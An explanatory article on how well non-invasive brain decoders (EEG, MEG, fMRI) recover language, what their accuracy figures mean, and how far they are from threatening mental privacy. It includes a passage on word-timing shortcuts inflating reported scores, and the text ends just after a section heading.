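# Forecasting how quickly non-invasive brain decoding will threaten mental privacy

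## What would a brain decoder have to do to threaten mental privacy?

Non-invasive brain decoding uses machine learning to work out what a person saw, heard, typed or thought from brain activity recorded outside the skull. The model, called a decoder, takes a recording and outputs a guess, which may be a word, a sentence or a picture. Researchers build decoders to restore communication to people who have lost their speech, and to learn how the brain represents language and images. The field is young and growing quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) indexes 920 reports and datasets on decoding language with and without surgery, and 511 of them date from 2024 or later.

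Implanted electrodes give much better signals than anything outside the head, but they require neurosurgery, which brings them under medical regulation. Portable headsets need no surgery, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental privacy*, describe the consumer market for them as essentially unregulated. Experts disagree about which devices pose the danger. Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that it would come from implants and certainly not from brain scanners. Rafael Yuste of Columbia University expects the fight to be about non-invasive commercial devices, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. However, Goebel was talking about scanners that nobody can take home, while Yuste has in mind headsets that anyone can buy.

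### What the sensors pick up

Two of the three main recording methods detect the brain's electrical activity directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields outside the head. Both signals come mainly from the same currents, which flow in the input branches of pyramidal neurons (Edgar, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography*). A single neuron's signal is far too faint to detect from outside the head, so both methods record only the combined activity of many neurons. *Evaluating the performance of optically pumped magnetometers (OPM)* (Sequeiros and Hamandi, 2024) puts the minimum for a detectable MEG signal at around 50,000 active neurons.

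EEG can take a reading every millisecond, but the skull conducts electricity poorly and smears the voltages on their way to the scalp. Each electrode therefore records a weighted sum of many sources. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* (Burle, Spieser and colleagues, 2015) gives the spatial resolution as roughly 5 to 9 cm. The smearing also distorts timing. When Burle and colleagues simulated two brain sources that peaked 150 milliseconds apart, the peaks at the scalp were only 73 milliseconds apart. A mathematical correction recovered most of the gap, though in a simulation without noise.

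Small patches of brain activity may not show at the scalp. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* (Pigorini, Avanzini et al., 2024) reviews studies of epilepsy patients with electrodes both inside and outside the skull. Scalp EEG detected 90% of epileptic discharges that covered more than 10 square centimetres of cortex, 10% of smaller ones, and none under 6 square centimetres. Researchers can detect fainter responses by repeating a stimulus and averaging the recordings, but they can't do this for a passing thought that occurs only once.

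Magnetic fields cross the skull almost undisturbed. MEG therefore keeps its millisecond timing and can locate activity to within about 2 to 5 mm, according to Brookes, Leggett and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetoencephalography with optically pumped magnetometers (OPM-MEG)*. The difficulty is strength. The brain's field measures about 100 femtotesla and the Earth's about 60 microtesla, some 600 million times more, which is why MEG normally needs a magnetically shielded room. Strength also falls with the square of distance, so a sensor 4 cm from a source receives a quarter of what it would at 2 cm. Conventional MEG sensors run at −269°C, and their insulation alone keeps them about 2 cm off the scalp, in a rigid helmet that the head must not move inside. (Newer wearable sensors relax some of this.)

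Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, by detecting the change when active tissue draws in oxygenated blood. It can do this even in deep regions, with a precision of a few millimetres. But the blood response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity, according to *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026). In one language experiment that Yang and colleagues list, the scanner took an image of the brain every 2 seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace, about five words go by between images, and the responses to all of them overlap.

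### One decoding run

Scientific American describes fMRI experiments at the University of Texas at Austin that followed the usual procedure. Volunteers lay in a scanner and listened to hours of storytelling podcasts. The researchers used the transcripts to pair every brain image with the words the person had just heard. These pairs are calibration data, recordings from the target person used to fit a decoder to that person.

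Next comes the fitting. A language model turns each stretch of transcript into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then fit an encoding model, which runs in the opposite direction from a decoder and predicts brain activity from text. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum for each small cube of brain tissue *v*:

predicted activity of *v* at time *t* = Σₖ *w*ᵥ,ₖ · *x*(*t* − *k*)

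Here *x* is the vector for the words heard *k* seconds earlier, and the calibration data determine the weights *w*. The model sums over several delays because the blood response is slow.

To decode a new recording, the program searches for text that would explain it. A language model proposes ways in which a sentence might continue, the encoding model predicts the brain activity for each, and the program keeps the candidates whose predictions lie closest to the real recording. Then it moves on to the next word. In terms of probability:

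P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

P(words) is the language-model prior, which is how likely each word sequence is before considering the recording. If the recording is mostly noise, P(recording | words) is nearly the same for every sentence, so the prior alone determines the output. The output can then be perfectly fluent and have nothing to do with the person in the scanner. Researchers can detect this with a noise control, in which they feed the system random signals in place of the recording and see how it scores.

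Many EEG and MEG decoders skip the encoding model and train a neural network to convert the signal directly into letters, words or sentences. Their sensors also pick up eye blinks, heartbeats and activity in the muscles of the face and neck. A scientist who wants to show that the decoded language comes from the brain has to rule out these other sources, but an eavesdropper could use any signal that revealed private information.

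The last step is to test the model on new recordings, made with a story that was not used in training. The new story matters as much as the new recordings, because if the test repeats training sentences, a system can score well by recognising them, even when the listener is new.

### What "80% accurate" means

Suppose the true sentence is "she left her keys at home" and the decoder outputs "she left her key at work". The word error rate is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. Here it is two substitutions divided by six words, or 33%. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters and spaces, which gives four edits divided by 25 characters, or 16%.

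Now suppose the output is "the woman forgot to bring her keys with her". Only "her keys" matches. Correcting the rest takes seven edits, which gives a word error rate of 117% (the rate can exceed 100% when the output contains extra words). Yet anyone who wanted to know whether she had her keys would learn more from this sentence than from the one that scored 33% but named the wrong building. For privacy, the gist can matter more than the wording. Yang and colleagues therefore treat exact transcription, recovery of meaning and choice among candidates as separate achievements that need separate tests. One test of meaning checks whether the decoder's text is closer to the true sentence than to any of 23 decoys. Guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

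Choosing among candidates is the easiest of these to misread. A decoder that picks the right word out of 50 in 80% of trials is far above the 2% expected from guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 49 words, each choice conveys about 3.8 bits of information out of a possible 5.6. But the experimenter has supplied the list, and usually the time at which the word occurs. If the person thinks of a word that is not on the list, the decoder will still return one of the 50 and be wrong every time. Reaching 80% accuracy in free transcription, which means roughly a 20% word error rate, is much harder because the system must work out how many words there were and select each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

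Any score of this kind therefore has to be reported with the size of the list. Yang and colleagues give the example of an EEG speech-synthesis study that reported listener accuracy for "intelligible utterances", where the listeners were choosing among four known Mandarin words and would have been right a quarter of the time by chance. Top-10 accuracy, which is how often the right answer is among the decoder's ten best guesses, also depends on the size of the list. Chance alone gives 20% on a list of 50 and 1% on a list of 1,000.

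### What surveillance would need

Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others learn the contents or states of their mind. Legal writers usually frame it as a right against unconsented access to brain data, but *On Neurorights* (2021) also reports a definition of it as the ability to keep thoughts protected against disclosure. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) explains that this ability matters because people normally protect their privacy by thinking about what to reveal, and a device that records thought itself captures it before they can make that choice. Brain signals also carry involuntary activity that a person may not be aware of and so cannot decide to withhold.

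For a decoder to take that control away, five conditions have to hold.

The observer needs access to a signal, either live or stored. To capture a live signal, the person has to wear or lie in a device. A brain can't be read magnetically from across a room because, by the inverse-square rule, a field of 100 femtotesla at 4 cm from its source would shrink to about 0.16 at one metre, well under the noise of the sensors themselves. Stored recordings carry a different risk. Jerry Tang, who worked on the Texas decoder, has warned that what a brain scan reveals a year from now may be very different from what it reveals today, so consent to a recording may cover more than the person knew.

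A decoder also needs calibration data. According to Goebel, brains resemble each other in overall structure but differ at the scale of a few millimetres, so researchers must spend many hours establishing the link between speech and brain activity for each new person. An observer without that data would need cross-subject transfer, which means using a decoder trained on other people. Alternatively, the data might already exist because the person once gave it to a laboratory or clinic.

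The decoded content must be worth having. Perceived speech is language that a person hears or reads, and a microphone in the room could often capture it more easily. Produced speech is language that a person speaks or types, and spyware on a computer already captures typing. Inner speech, which a person only thinks, can't be captured in these ways, so decoding it would add most to what an observer could learn. However, laboratory studies of inner speech usually ask people to rehearse a given word or sentence silently. Yang and colleagues point out that this samples only part of inner speech, which can also be condensed, unprompted or more like a dialogue.

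How accurate a decoder must be depends on the question and on how many people the observer asks. Suppose an employer screens 10,000 workers for a mental state that 100 of them are in, using a device that is right 90% of the time both for workers in that state and for those who are not. It will flag 90 workers correctly and 990 wrongly, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged workers will be in that state. A false reading does not reveal anyone's mental state, but it can still lead to someone losing a job. Tang and his adviser Alexander Huth concluded that nobody should use brain decoding in the legal system, or anywhere else that its mistakes would have real consequences.

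Finally, surveillance has to work without the person's cooperation. The laboratory procedure requires cooperation during calibration, when the volunteer must attend to the stories, and again during decoding. Goebel argued that secret access to a person's mind was therefore "virtually impossible", because someone could defeat the decoder by silently doing a different task. The argument is sound as long as both stages require cooperation, but it applies less well to people who don't know they are being decoded, since they have no reason to think of something else.

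### Five stages of threat

Different intrusions need different combinations of these conditions, and they fall into five stages.

| Stage | What the observer learns | Signal | Calibration on the target | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental states, or who the person is | Wearable device | Little or none for states; an earlier recording for identity | Wears the device, but need not know of the inference |
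| 2 | What the person perceives or types | Laboratory recording | Extensive | Full |
| 3 | What the person silently thinks | Laboratory recording | Extensive | Full |
| 4 | What an unwilling person perceives or thinks | Scanner | Taken under pressure, reused, or replaced by other people's data | None |
| 5 | What many people perceive or think | Wearable devices | None | None, perhaps without their knowledge |

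Stage 1 requires the least from the decoder, which doesn't have to recover words. It only has to detect a state such as alertness, tiredness or anxiety, or a pattern of activity distinctive enough to pick one person out of a group. Modest accuracy can be enough if the person wears the device for hours and the observer can combine its readings with other data. A company might infer someone's mental health or political allegiance from that combination. Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, two ethicists quoted in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, fear that laws protecting only the raw recordings will leave companies free to sell such inferences.

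At stage 2, the decoder recovers specific content, but the volunteer has agreed to everything and the experimenter usually knows the right answer. Success at this stage removes only one obstacle to surveillance, inaccuracy. At stage 3, the volunteer is still willing, but there is no outside record of when a silent sentence began or what words it contained, so the decoder is harder to train and check. In a convincing demonstration, the person would choose the content freely, keep it from the system, and confirm afterwards whether the output was right.

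Stage 4 is forced interrogation, which Huth said was the first thing the team feared. The observer has the best equipment, but the subject has every reason to spoil the recording. Moving the head may be enough to spoil it, since neither fMRI nor conventional MEG tolerates much movement. A subject who lies still can think about something else. The decoder must also be more accurate than at stage 3, because the subject is the only person who could confirm its output and will not do so.

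Stage 5 needs every condition at once. The decoder has to work with the weak signal that a wearable device can get in daily life, without calibration to each person, and the number of errors grows with the number of people. It is easier than stage 4 in one respect, because most of its targets would not be resisting. The stages therefore need not arrive in order. A wearable device that could detect only whether its owner recognised a face or a brand would be a narrow form of stage 5, and it could arrive before any scanner can extract a sentence from someone determined to withhold it.

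## How well can language be decoded without surgery?

The best non-invasive system correctly decodes about three in five words when a volunteer types sentences inside an MEG scanner. Speech that a person only hears is harder to decode. Decoders can sometimes recover its gist or pick the right recording from a list, but rarely its wording. All of these results belong to stage 2 and come from willing volunteers and many hours of recordings.

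The scores also depend on what information the experimenter gives the decoder in advance, such as a list of possible answers, the exact moment of each keystroke, or the start and end of each sentence.

### The gist of a story from fMRI

Until a few years ago, non-invasive decoders could only identify which of a small set of words or phrases a person had heard. The Texas decoder from the previous section, described in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023), produced continuous text. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner to train it, Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre.

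To decode a new story, the program first estimates from activity in auditory and speech areas when the person heard each new word. At every word, the language model extends each sentence on a shortlist, and the program scores each candidate *S* by comparing the recorded activity R with the encoding model's prediction, R̂(S):

log P(R | S) = −½ (R − R̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − R̂(S)) + constant

The matrix Σ describes the encoding model's usual errors, so a mismatch counts for less where the model predicts brain activity poorly. Keeping a shortlist of candidates works better than keeping a single guess, because evidence about a word arrives over several seconds and a candidate that looked weak at first can later become the most likely.

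The researchers tested the decoder on a story it had not been trained on. For 72 to 82% of that story, depending on the listener, the output was closer in meaning to the true words than expected by chance. The word error rate was 92 to 94%, but Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, notes that this measure is misleading for a decoder that aims at the gist. In one example, the listener heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder returned "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is right, even though the word error rate is 129%. But the output is also about the wrong person, which would matter more than the wording to anyone using it to learn about the speaker.

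### Picking the right recording with MEG or EEG

MEG and EEG, unlike fMRI, are fast enough to follow individual words. In 2023, Alexandre Défossez and colleagues at Meta used this speed in a method that recognises speech without transcribing it.

They used recordings of people listening to stories and sentences, cut them into three-second pieces, and paired each piece with the sound that the person was hearing. An existing speech model converted each piece of sound into a set of numbers, *y*. A new network converted each brain recording into a set of numbers of the same size, *z*, with one layer that adjusted for differences between participants. Training pulled each *z* towards its own *y* and away from the *y* of every other sound in the batch. For a batch of N pairs, the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

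L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · yⱼ) ]

The product z · y measures how well a recording and a sound match, and the fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives the correct sound. With four sounds in the batch, a model that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. If the correct sound scores 2 and the others score 0, its probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. Researchers call this contrastive learning because the model learns only to tell the correct sound from the others.

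At test time the program computes *z* for a new recording and ranks all the sounds on a list of more than 1,000. Later papers by members of the same group give different accuracies for MEG. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a top-10 accuracy of up to 41%, against a chance level of 0.1%. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* gives 70%. A chance level of 0.1% fits a single guess from 1,000 sounds, whereas ten guesses would succeed 1% of the time by chance. So 41% must be how often the first guess was right, and 70% is the top-10 accuracy.

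EEG did much worse than MEG, with top-10 accuracy of about 18% on one dataset and 26% on another. The higher score came from a much shorter list of candidates. The MEG and EEG studies also used different volunteers, who listened to different material, so the sensors may not account for the whole gap.

This method can't transcribe an unknown conversation, because the true sound has to be among the candidates. An observer could use it to find out which of 1,000 known broadcasts someone was following, but would need the audio of all of them. (Later systems decode heard speech word by word, and the next section examines what their scores are worth.)

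### Typed sentences

After studying heard language, Meta's researchers turned to language that people produce. Lévy and colleagues built Brain2Qwerty, which decodes sentences from brain activity recorded while people type them. They recruited 35 skilled typists in Spain and recorded 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five people who did both. Each session lasted about an hour. The volunteers read a short sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. As they typed, the screen showed a small square that turned slightly at every keystroke instead of the letters. This kept their eyes in one place so that reading movements could not contaminate the signal, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*.

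For each keystroke, the first part of the decoder takes half a second of recording, from 200 milliseconds before the key press to 300 after it, and estimates the probability of each of 29 characters. The next part is a transformer, a network that compares all the positions in a sequence, and it revises these estimates in the light of the whole sentence. Last comes a simple language model that has learned from Spanish Wikipedia which letters tend to follow which, in runs of up to nine. The program combines the two kinds of evidence for each character *c*:

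score(c) = log P(c | brain signal) + α · log P(c | preceding letters)

The weight α controls how much influence the language model has relative to the brain signal. The researchers tried a range of values and chose 5.

One test sentence shows what each part contributes. A volunteer typed LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The first network alone produced LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS. Adding the transformer produced LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS, and the language model then corrected every remaining error.

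The character error rates improved slightly between the preprint and the version published in Nature Neuroscience in 2026. Dolan reports the new MEG figures, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* also gives the EEG figure.

| Character error rate | Preprint, 2025 | Nature Neuroscience, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, average | 32% | 29% |
| MEG, best participant | 19% | 18% |
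| EEG, average | 67% | 65% |

In the preprint, the error rate for the worst MEG participant was 45%, still far lower than the 61% for the best EEG participant. Even the best sentences decoded from EEG rarely made sense. When one volunteer typed LA PRESENCIA DE LOS TIPOS IMPONE LOS RETOS, the decoder returned LA DECLARADA DE LOS CELOS ERAN A LOS ACTOS. The words are real Spanish, but almost the only ones that match the original are articles and prepositions.

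Alexander Huth, who supervised the Texas work, called Brain2Qwerty "a real step in decoding" in Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*. The test was narrow, however, because the experiment used only 128 different sentences and the researchers set aside a tenth of them, about 13, for the final test. They kept similar sentences together when dividing the set, so the decoder could not score well by memorising a near copy. But on words that never appeared in training, the character error rate before the language model's corrections was 68%, about the same as the average for EEG.

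Version 1 also requires the time of each keypress to cut the recording into half-second windows, and these times reveal the number of characters. Anyone who has them probably already has access to the keyboard. The times might also have helped the decoder identify letters, since typists press some keys faster than others. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signal with synthetic signals that kept the arrangement of the windows. Accuracy was averaged so that rare letters counted as much as common ones. It fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance, so timing explains very little of the score.

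### Why typing mainly reveals finger movements

When someone types a letter, the motor cortex, which controls movement, sends a command to a particular finger and produces a strong signal at a predictable moment. Lévy and colleagues found that a very simple classifier could tell left-hand from right-hand keystrokes 74% of the time with MEG and 64% with EEG. Accuracy peaked 40 milliseconds after the key press, when the movement was already under way.

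The decoder's mistakes are further evidence that it relies on typing movements. It tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, with a correlation of 0.73 between distance and confusion rate, whereas a decoder that read letters as units of language might confuse letters that sound alike. When the researchers sorted the network's internal representations into two groups, without using information about which hand typed what, the groups matched the left and right halves of the keyboard exactly.

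One volunteer meant to type EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks") but typed EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS. Brain2Qwerty returned the intended sentence. Lévy and colleagues credit the language model with the correction, but almost all the wrong letters are one key to the left of the intended letters. The volunteer's right hand may have made the correct movements from the wrong position, in which case the brain signal would have contained the intended sentence.

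A companion preprint on the same volunteers, which Dolan describes, also found traces in the signal of the brain planning words, syllables and letters before each key was pressed. But the decoder gets most of its accuracy from typing movements, so its success is little evidence that MEG could pick up a sentence that someone thinks without typing. Lévy and colleagues note that people who cannot move at all would need a different training task, perhaps one based on imagined typing.

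Signals from the muscles themselves are even easier to decode. In *Myovox*, Madishetty (2026) used 31 sensors on the face of one person speaking aloud and reached a word error rate of 18.5% without using the sound. An earlier system that *Myovox* cites reached 12.2% when its single speaker mouthed words silently. Neither system reads the brain, but an eavesdropper would find silent mouthing easier to decode than silent thought.

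### Brain2Qwerty without the keystroke times

In June 2026 Meta released a second version. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine healthy volunteers with MEG for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in all. Each person typed about 2,400 sentences, compared with about 250 in the first study, and the sentences were much more varied. The volunteers heard each sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text.

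The new decoder works on a continuous recording and does not need the keystroke times. At each moment its encoder, the network that reads the brain signal, outputs either a character or a blank. The program then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". Many different sequences collapse to the same text, and training adds up the probabilities of all of them:

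L = −log Σ_π Π_t P(π_t | recording)

Here π runs over every sequence that collapses to the correct sentence, and t runs over the moments in the recording. The researchers have to supply the sentence but not the timing of its letters. Speech recognition uses the same technique, called connectionist temporal classification.

In *Text Without Typing*, a second network called the aligner averages the encoder's internal numbers for the letters of each word into a single vector. It learns to make this vector resemble the one that Qwen3, an open language model, uses for the same word. A version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on these data then takes the letters and the word vectors and writes a corrected sentence.

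The average word error rate was 39%. For the best participant it was 22%, and The Decoder reports that 28% of that person's sentences were decoded perfectly and 47% had at most one wrong word. (Meta's announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), rounds the 47% up to "more than half".) Other participants did far worse. *Text Without Typing* gives a median error rate of 47.8%. If that figure comes from the same final system, at least five of the nine participants were at or above it, and a few good participants pulled the average down. Differences this large matter for any use of the technology on a particular person, because nobody could know that person's results in advance.

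In its announcement, Meta compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% corresponds to the best word error rate of the Texas decoder, which used a different scanner to reconstruct stories that people heard and was not designed to recover the exact words. The closest like-for-like comparison runs the language model from version 1 on the new encoder's output. This gives 57% word accuracy, so the fine-tuned Qwen3 adds four percentage points. Much of the remaining progress probably comes from the larger dataset, since accuracy was still improving with more data when all the recordings had been used.

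The team also had three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to lower the error rate by changing the code and running experiments. The agents beat a standard optimisation method, but on a more open-ended version of the task, their changes crashed most of the computing jobs.

### When the language model makes up a sentence

The Decoder gives the average scores for the encoder alone and with each type of language model.

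| Decoder | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with version 1's letter-sequence model | 43% | 26% |
| Encoder with fine-tuned Qwen3 (version 2) | 39% | 31% |

Qwen3 gets more words right than the letter-sequence model, but also more characters wrong. The letter-sequence model makes small repairs and stays close to what the encoder produced, even if the result isn't a word. Qwen3 produces fluent sentences even when the brain signal carries little information. For the participant with the worst results, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only one of the seven words, "not", is correct.

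A reader could see at once that LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS was a failed decoding, but the sentence about the stairs shows no sign of being wrong. Someone using the decoder as a communication aid could reject that sentence. An observer decoding someone else's typing might believe it and conclude that a fall had happened when it hadn't. More fluent output can therefore make a decoder more dangerous to the person being decoded, even if it reads the brain no more accurately.

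Madishetty reports that Qwen3 improved the word error rate by about six percentage points when the researchers gave it only the encoder's letters. When they also gave it the word vectors, the improvement was 16 points. So most of the gain depended on extra information that the aligner had extracted from the recording, rather than on guesswork. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the encoder's quality matters most for the final result.

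### Does it work in real time?

Meta's announcement calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder's account of the paper says the system still lacks this ability. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says the system produces nothing until the typing has finished.

The paper's abstract supports the more cautious reading. It uses "real-time" to describe the MEG recordings that go into the decoder, and it does not report text appearing while a volunteer types. The design also suggests this reading, because Qwen3 corrects a sequence of characters after the encoder has produced it. Version 2 does remove one obstacle to live use, the need for keystroke times. The Next Web lists this need as a limit of the current design, but it applies only to version 1. Until someone demonstrates live output, version 2 counts as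 a system that decodes completed recordings.

The delay matters less for privacy than for a patient who wants to hold a conversation, because an observer can wait for the end of a sentence or decode a stored recording months later.

### The meaning of a whole sentence from MEG

Typing gives the decoder a burst of motor activity for every letter, but listening provides no comparable signal. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) argue in *The Semantic Bottleneck* that meaning may therefore be a better target than words when a person is only listening. The brain represents meaning across many regions and updates it more slowly than sounds, so a blurred and noisy recording may preserve meaning better.

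Their decoder converts the MEG response to an entire sentence into one vector of 1,536 numbers. Training moves this vector towards a text-embedding model's vector for the true sentence. Other terms in the loss keep the vectors spread out, because a network trained on little data can otherwise give almost the same output every time. To turn the decoder's vector into text, a separate model generates a first guess, then repeatedly computes the guess's vector, measures its distance from the decoder's vector, and revises the wording until the two are close.

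The training data came from one person, who listened to about 62 hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The decoder doesn't need word timings, but the researchers did mark where each sentence began and ended. Its outputs are loosely related to the originals at best. For example, it decoded "That will do" as "Yes! That's cool", and a sentence about a lone sentinel standing on a rock as one about a charred cliff near Melbourne.

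The average word error rate was 193%, partly because the decoder writes more words than the person heard. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the decoder scored 0.830, only 0.011 above the noise control, which used no brain signal. On Landau and colleagues' other measure, the similarity between the vectors of the true and decoded sentences, the decoder beat noise more clearly, by 6 percentage points.

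The recordings contain some information about meaning, but far too little to tell an observer what a person heard. The decoder was also strongly biased towards the stories it was trained on. A system trained only on Sherlock Holmes stories will tend to produce Victorian-sounding text whatever the listener hears. Researchers would need more varied recordings to find out how much of the method's success carries over to ordinary conversation.

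### How far behind are implants?

Comparisons with implants usually mix different tasks. For example, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports that its decoder picked the right word from a list of 50 in 20% of cases, compared with 39.5% for an earlier implant. But the non-invasive volunteers were perceiving words, whereas the implant recorded from the motor cortex of someone trying to speak, so we can't conclude from these figures that implants are only twice as good.

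Typing allows a closer match. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested an implant in two paralyzed people, one with the degenerative disease ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Both tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. The one with the spinal cord injury reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

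| | Brain2Qwerty version 2 | Typing implant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nine healthy volunteers | Two people with paralysis |
| Task | Real finger movements | Attempted finger movements |
| Sensors | MEG scanner around the head | Six electrode arrays in the motor cortex |
| Recordings to fit the decoder | Ten hours per person | As few as 30 sentences |
| Language model | Fine-tuned Qwen3 | Five-word-sequence model |
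| Word error rate | 39% on average, 22% at best | 1.6% for one participant |
| Output | After the sentence | Live |

The implant makes about one mistake in every 60 words. Brain2Qwerty makes one in every two or three on average, and one in every four or five for its best participant. The comparison is imperfect because the Meta volunteers could move their fingers. If anything, this should have helped them, because their decoder could learn from real keystrokes, while the implant's decoder had only attempts to learn from.

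Better software doesn't explain the implant's lead either, since its language model looks only at short runs of words and is far simpler than Qwen3. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that in one participant, the decoder estimates the next character every 120 milliseconds from the previous 300 milliseconds of activity on 384 channels. Those electrodes sit inside the tissue that controls the movement and can pick up the firing of nearby neurons, while an MEG sensor outside the head can detect activity only when tens of thousands of neurons are active together. The motor cortex clearly contains enough information to identify nearly every keystroke, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from how much of that information reaches the sensors.

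## How much of the reported language accuracy comes from the brain?

When decoders identify words that a person hears, the brain contributes much less to their accuracy than the published scores suggest. In 2026 two research groups replaced the brain recordings with random signals, and leading word-by-word decoders scored almost as well as before. The decoders had learned to use the timing of the words, which the experimenters had accidentally revealed. The brain contributes more to the accuracy of typing decoders and of the method that matches a recording to a list of known sounds.

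### Decoding one word at a time

The word-by-word method comes from *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025), by Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta. They gathered nine sets of EEG and MEG recordings in which 723 people read or listened to a total of five million words of English, French or Dutch.

For each word, the program takes the three seconds of recording that start when the word does. One network turns this window into a vector, and a transformer then revises the vector using those of the other words in the sentence. Training brings the revised vector closer to the one that T5, a language model, uses for the true word. To decode a new recording, the program picks the word from a fixed list whose T5 vector is closest to the revised vector.

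With a list of the 250 most common words, top-10 accuracy reached 37% on the best dataset, compared with 4% by chance. This score gives rare and common words equal weight. In one of the better results, the decoder rendered "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" as "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

The transformer improved accuracy by an average of 50% over a network that handled each window alone, and the gain seemed to come from context. D'Ascoli and colleagues had also taken the sensible precautions of using a transformer with no prior training on language and excluding from the test set any sentence that anyone had heard or read in the training set.

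### How two windows reveal the length of a word

Three seconds is much longer than a spoken word, so neighbouring windows contain mostly the same stretch of recording. The effect of this overlap is easier to see with a single sensor that gives a reading every tenth of a second and windows of only six readings.

| Time (seconds) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
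| Window for word 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | | |
| Window for word 2 | | | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The network receives the two rows as separate lists, without the times. But it can work out the gap between them by sliding one list along the other until they match. For a shift of *d* readings, the mismatch is

D(d) = Σₙ (x₁[n + d] − x₂[n])²

where the sum covers the readings that overlap. D is 197 for a shift of one, 0 for a shift of two and 125 for a shift of three. The second word therefore began 0.2 seconds after the first. A word that short could easily be "the" or "of" but is very unlikely to be "elephant". Nothing in this calculation requires the readings to come from a brain, and random numbers would reveal the gap just as well.

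Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones of the University of Oxford described this flaw in September 2026, in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*. In their recordings, neighbouring windows shared 90.6% of their readings on average, which means a new word began about every 0.28 seconds. The gap between word onsets correlated with word length at 0.90.

Versions of the decoder were trained on MEG from one person who had listened to around 80 hours of speech. The decoder had to choose among 50 common words, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time. It was also trained on artificial signals made of smoothed random pulses, cut into windows at the true word onsets.

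| Input | Accuracy of the first guess |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words in a sentence decoded together | 22.3% |
| One continuous artificial signal per sentence, decoded together | 22.0% |
| Only the time until the next word, decoded together | 22.9% |
| MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| A new artificial signal for every window, decoded together | 5.8% |

The first three scores are nearly the same, so adding the MEG signal to the timing barely improved accuracy. The recordings do contain information about words, since the fourth score, 9.5%, is nearly five times chance. The decoder failed to use this information when it also had the timing, probably because a network that can reduce its training error in an easy way tends not to learn a harder one.

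In two of the nine original datasets, people read words that appeared on a screen at a constant pace, so the gaps between words carried no information. These were the only two in which the transformer brought no improvement.

The previous section compared this method's 20% accuracy on a 50-word list with an implant's 39.5%. Timing alone reaches 22.9% on a list of the same length, although with different recordings, so the implant's real lead is probably much larger. The flaw can also make a decoder appear to work on new people. When Jayalath and Parker Jones tested their artificial-signal decoder with the word timings of 32 other listeners, it stayed about as accurate as the decoder trained on MEG.

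### Word counts and sentence lengths leak too

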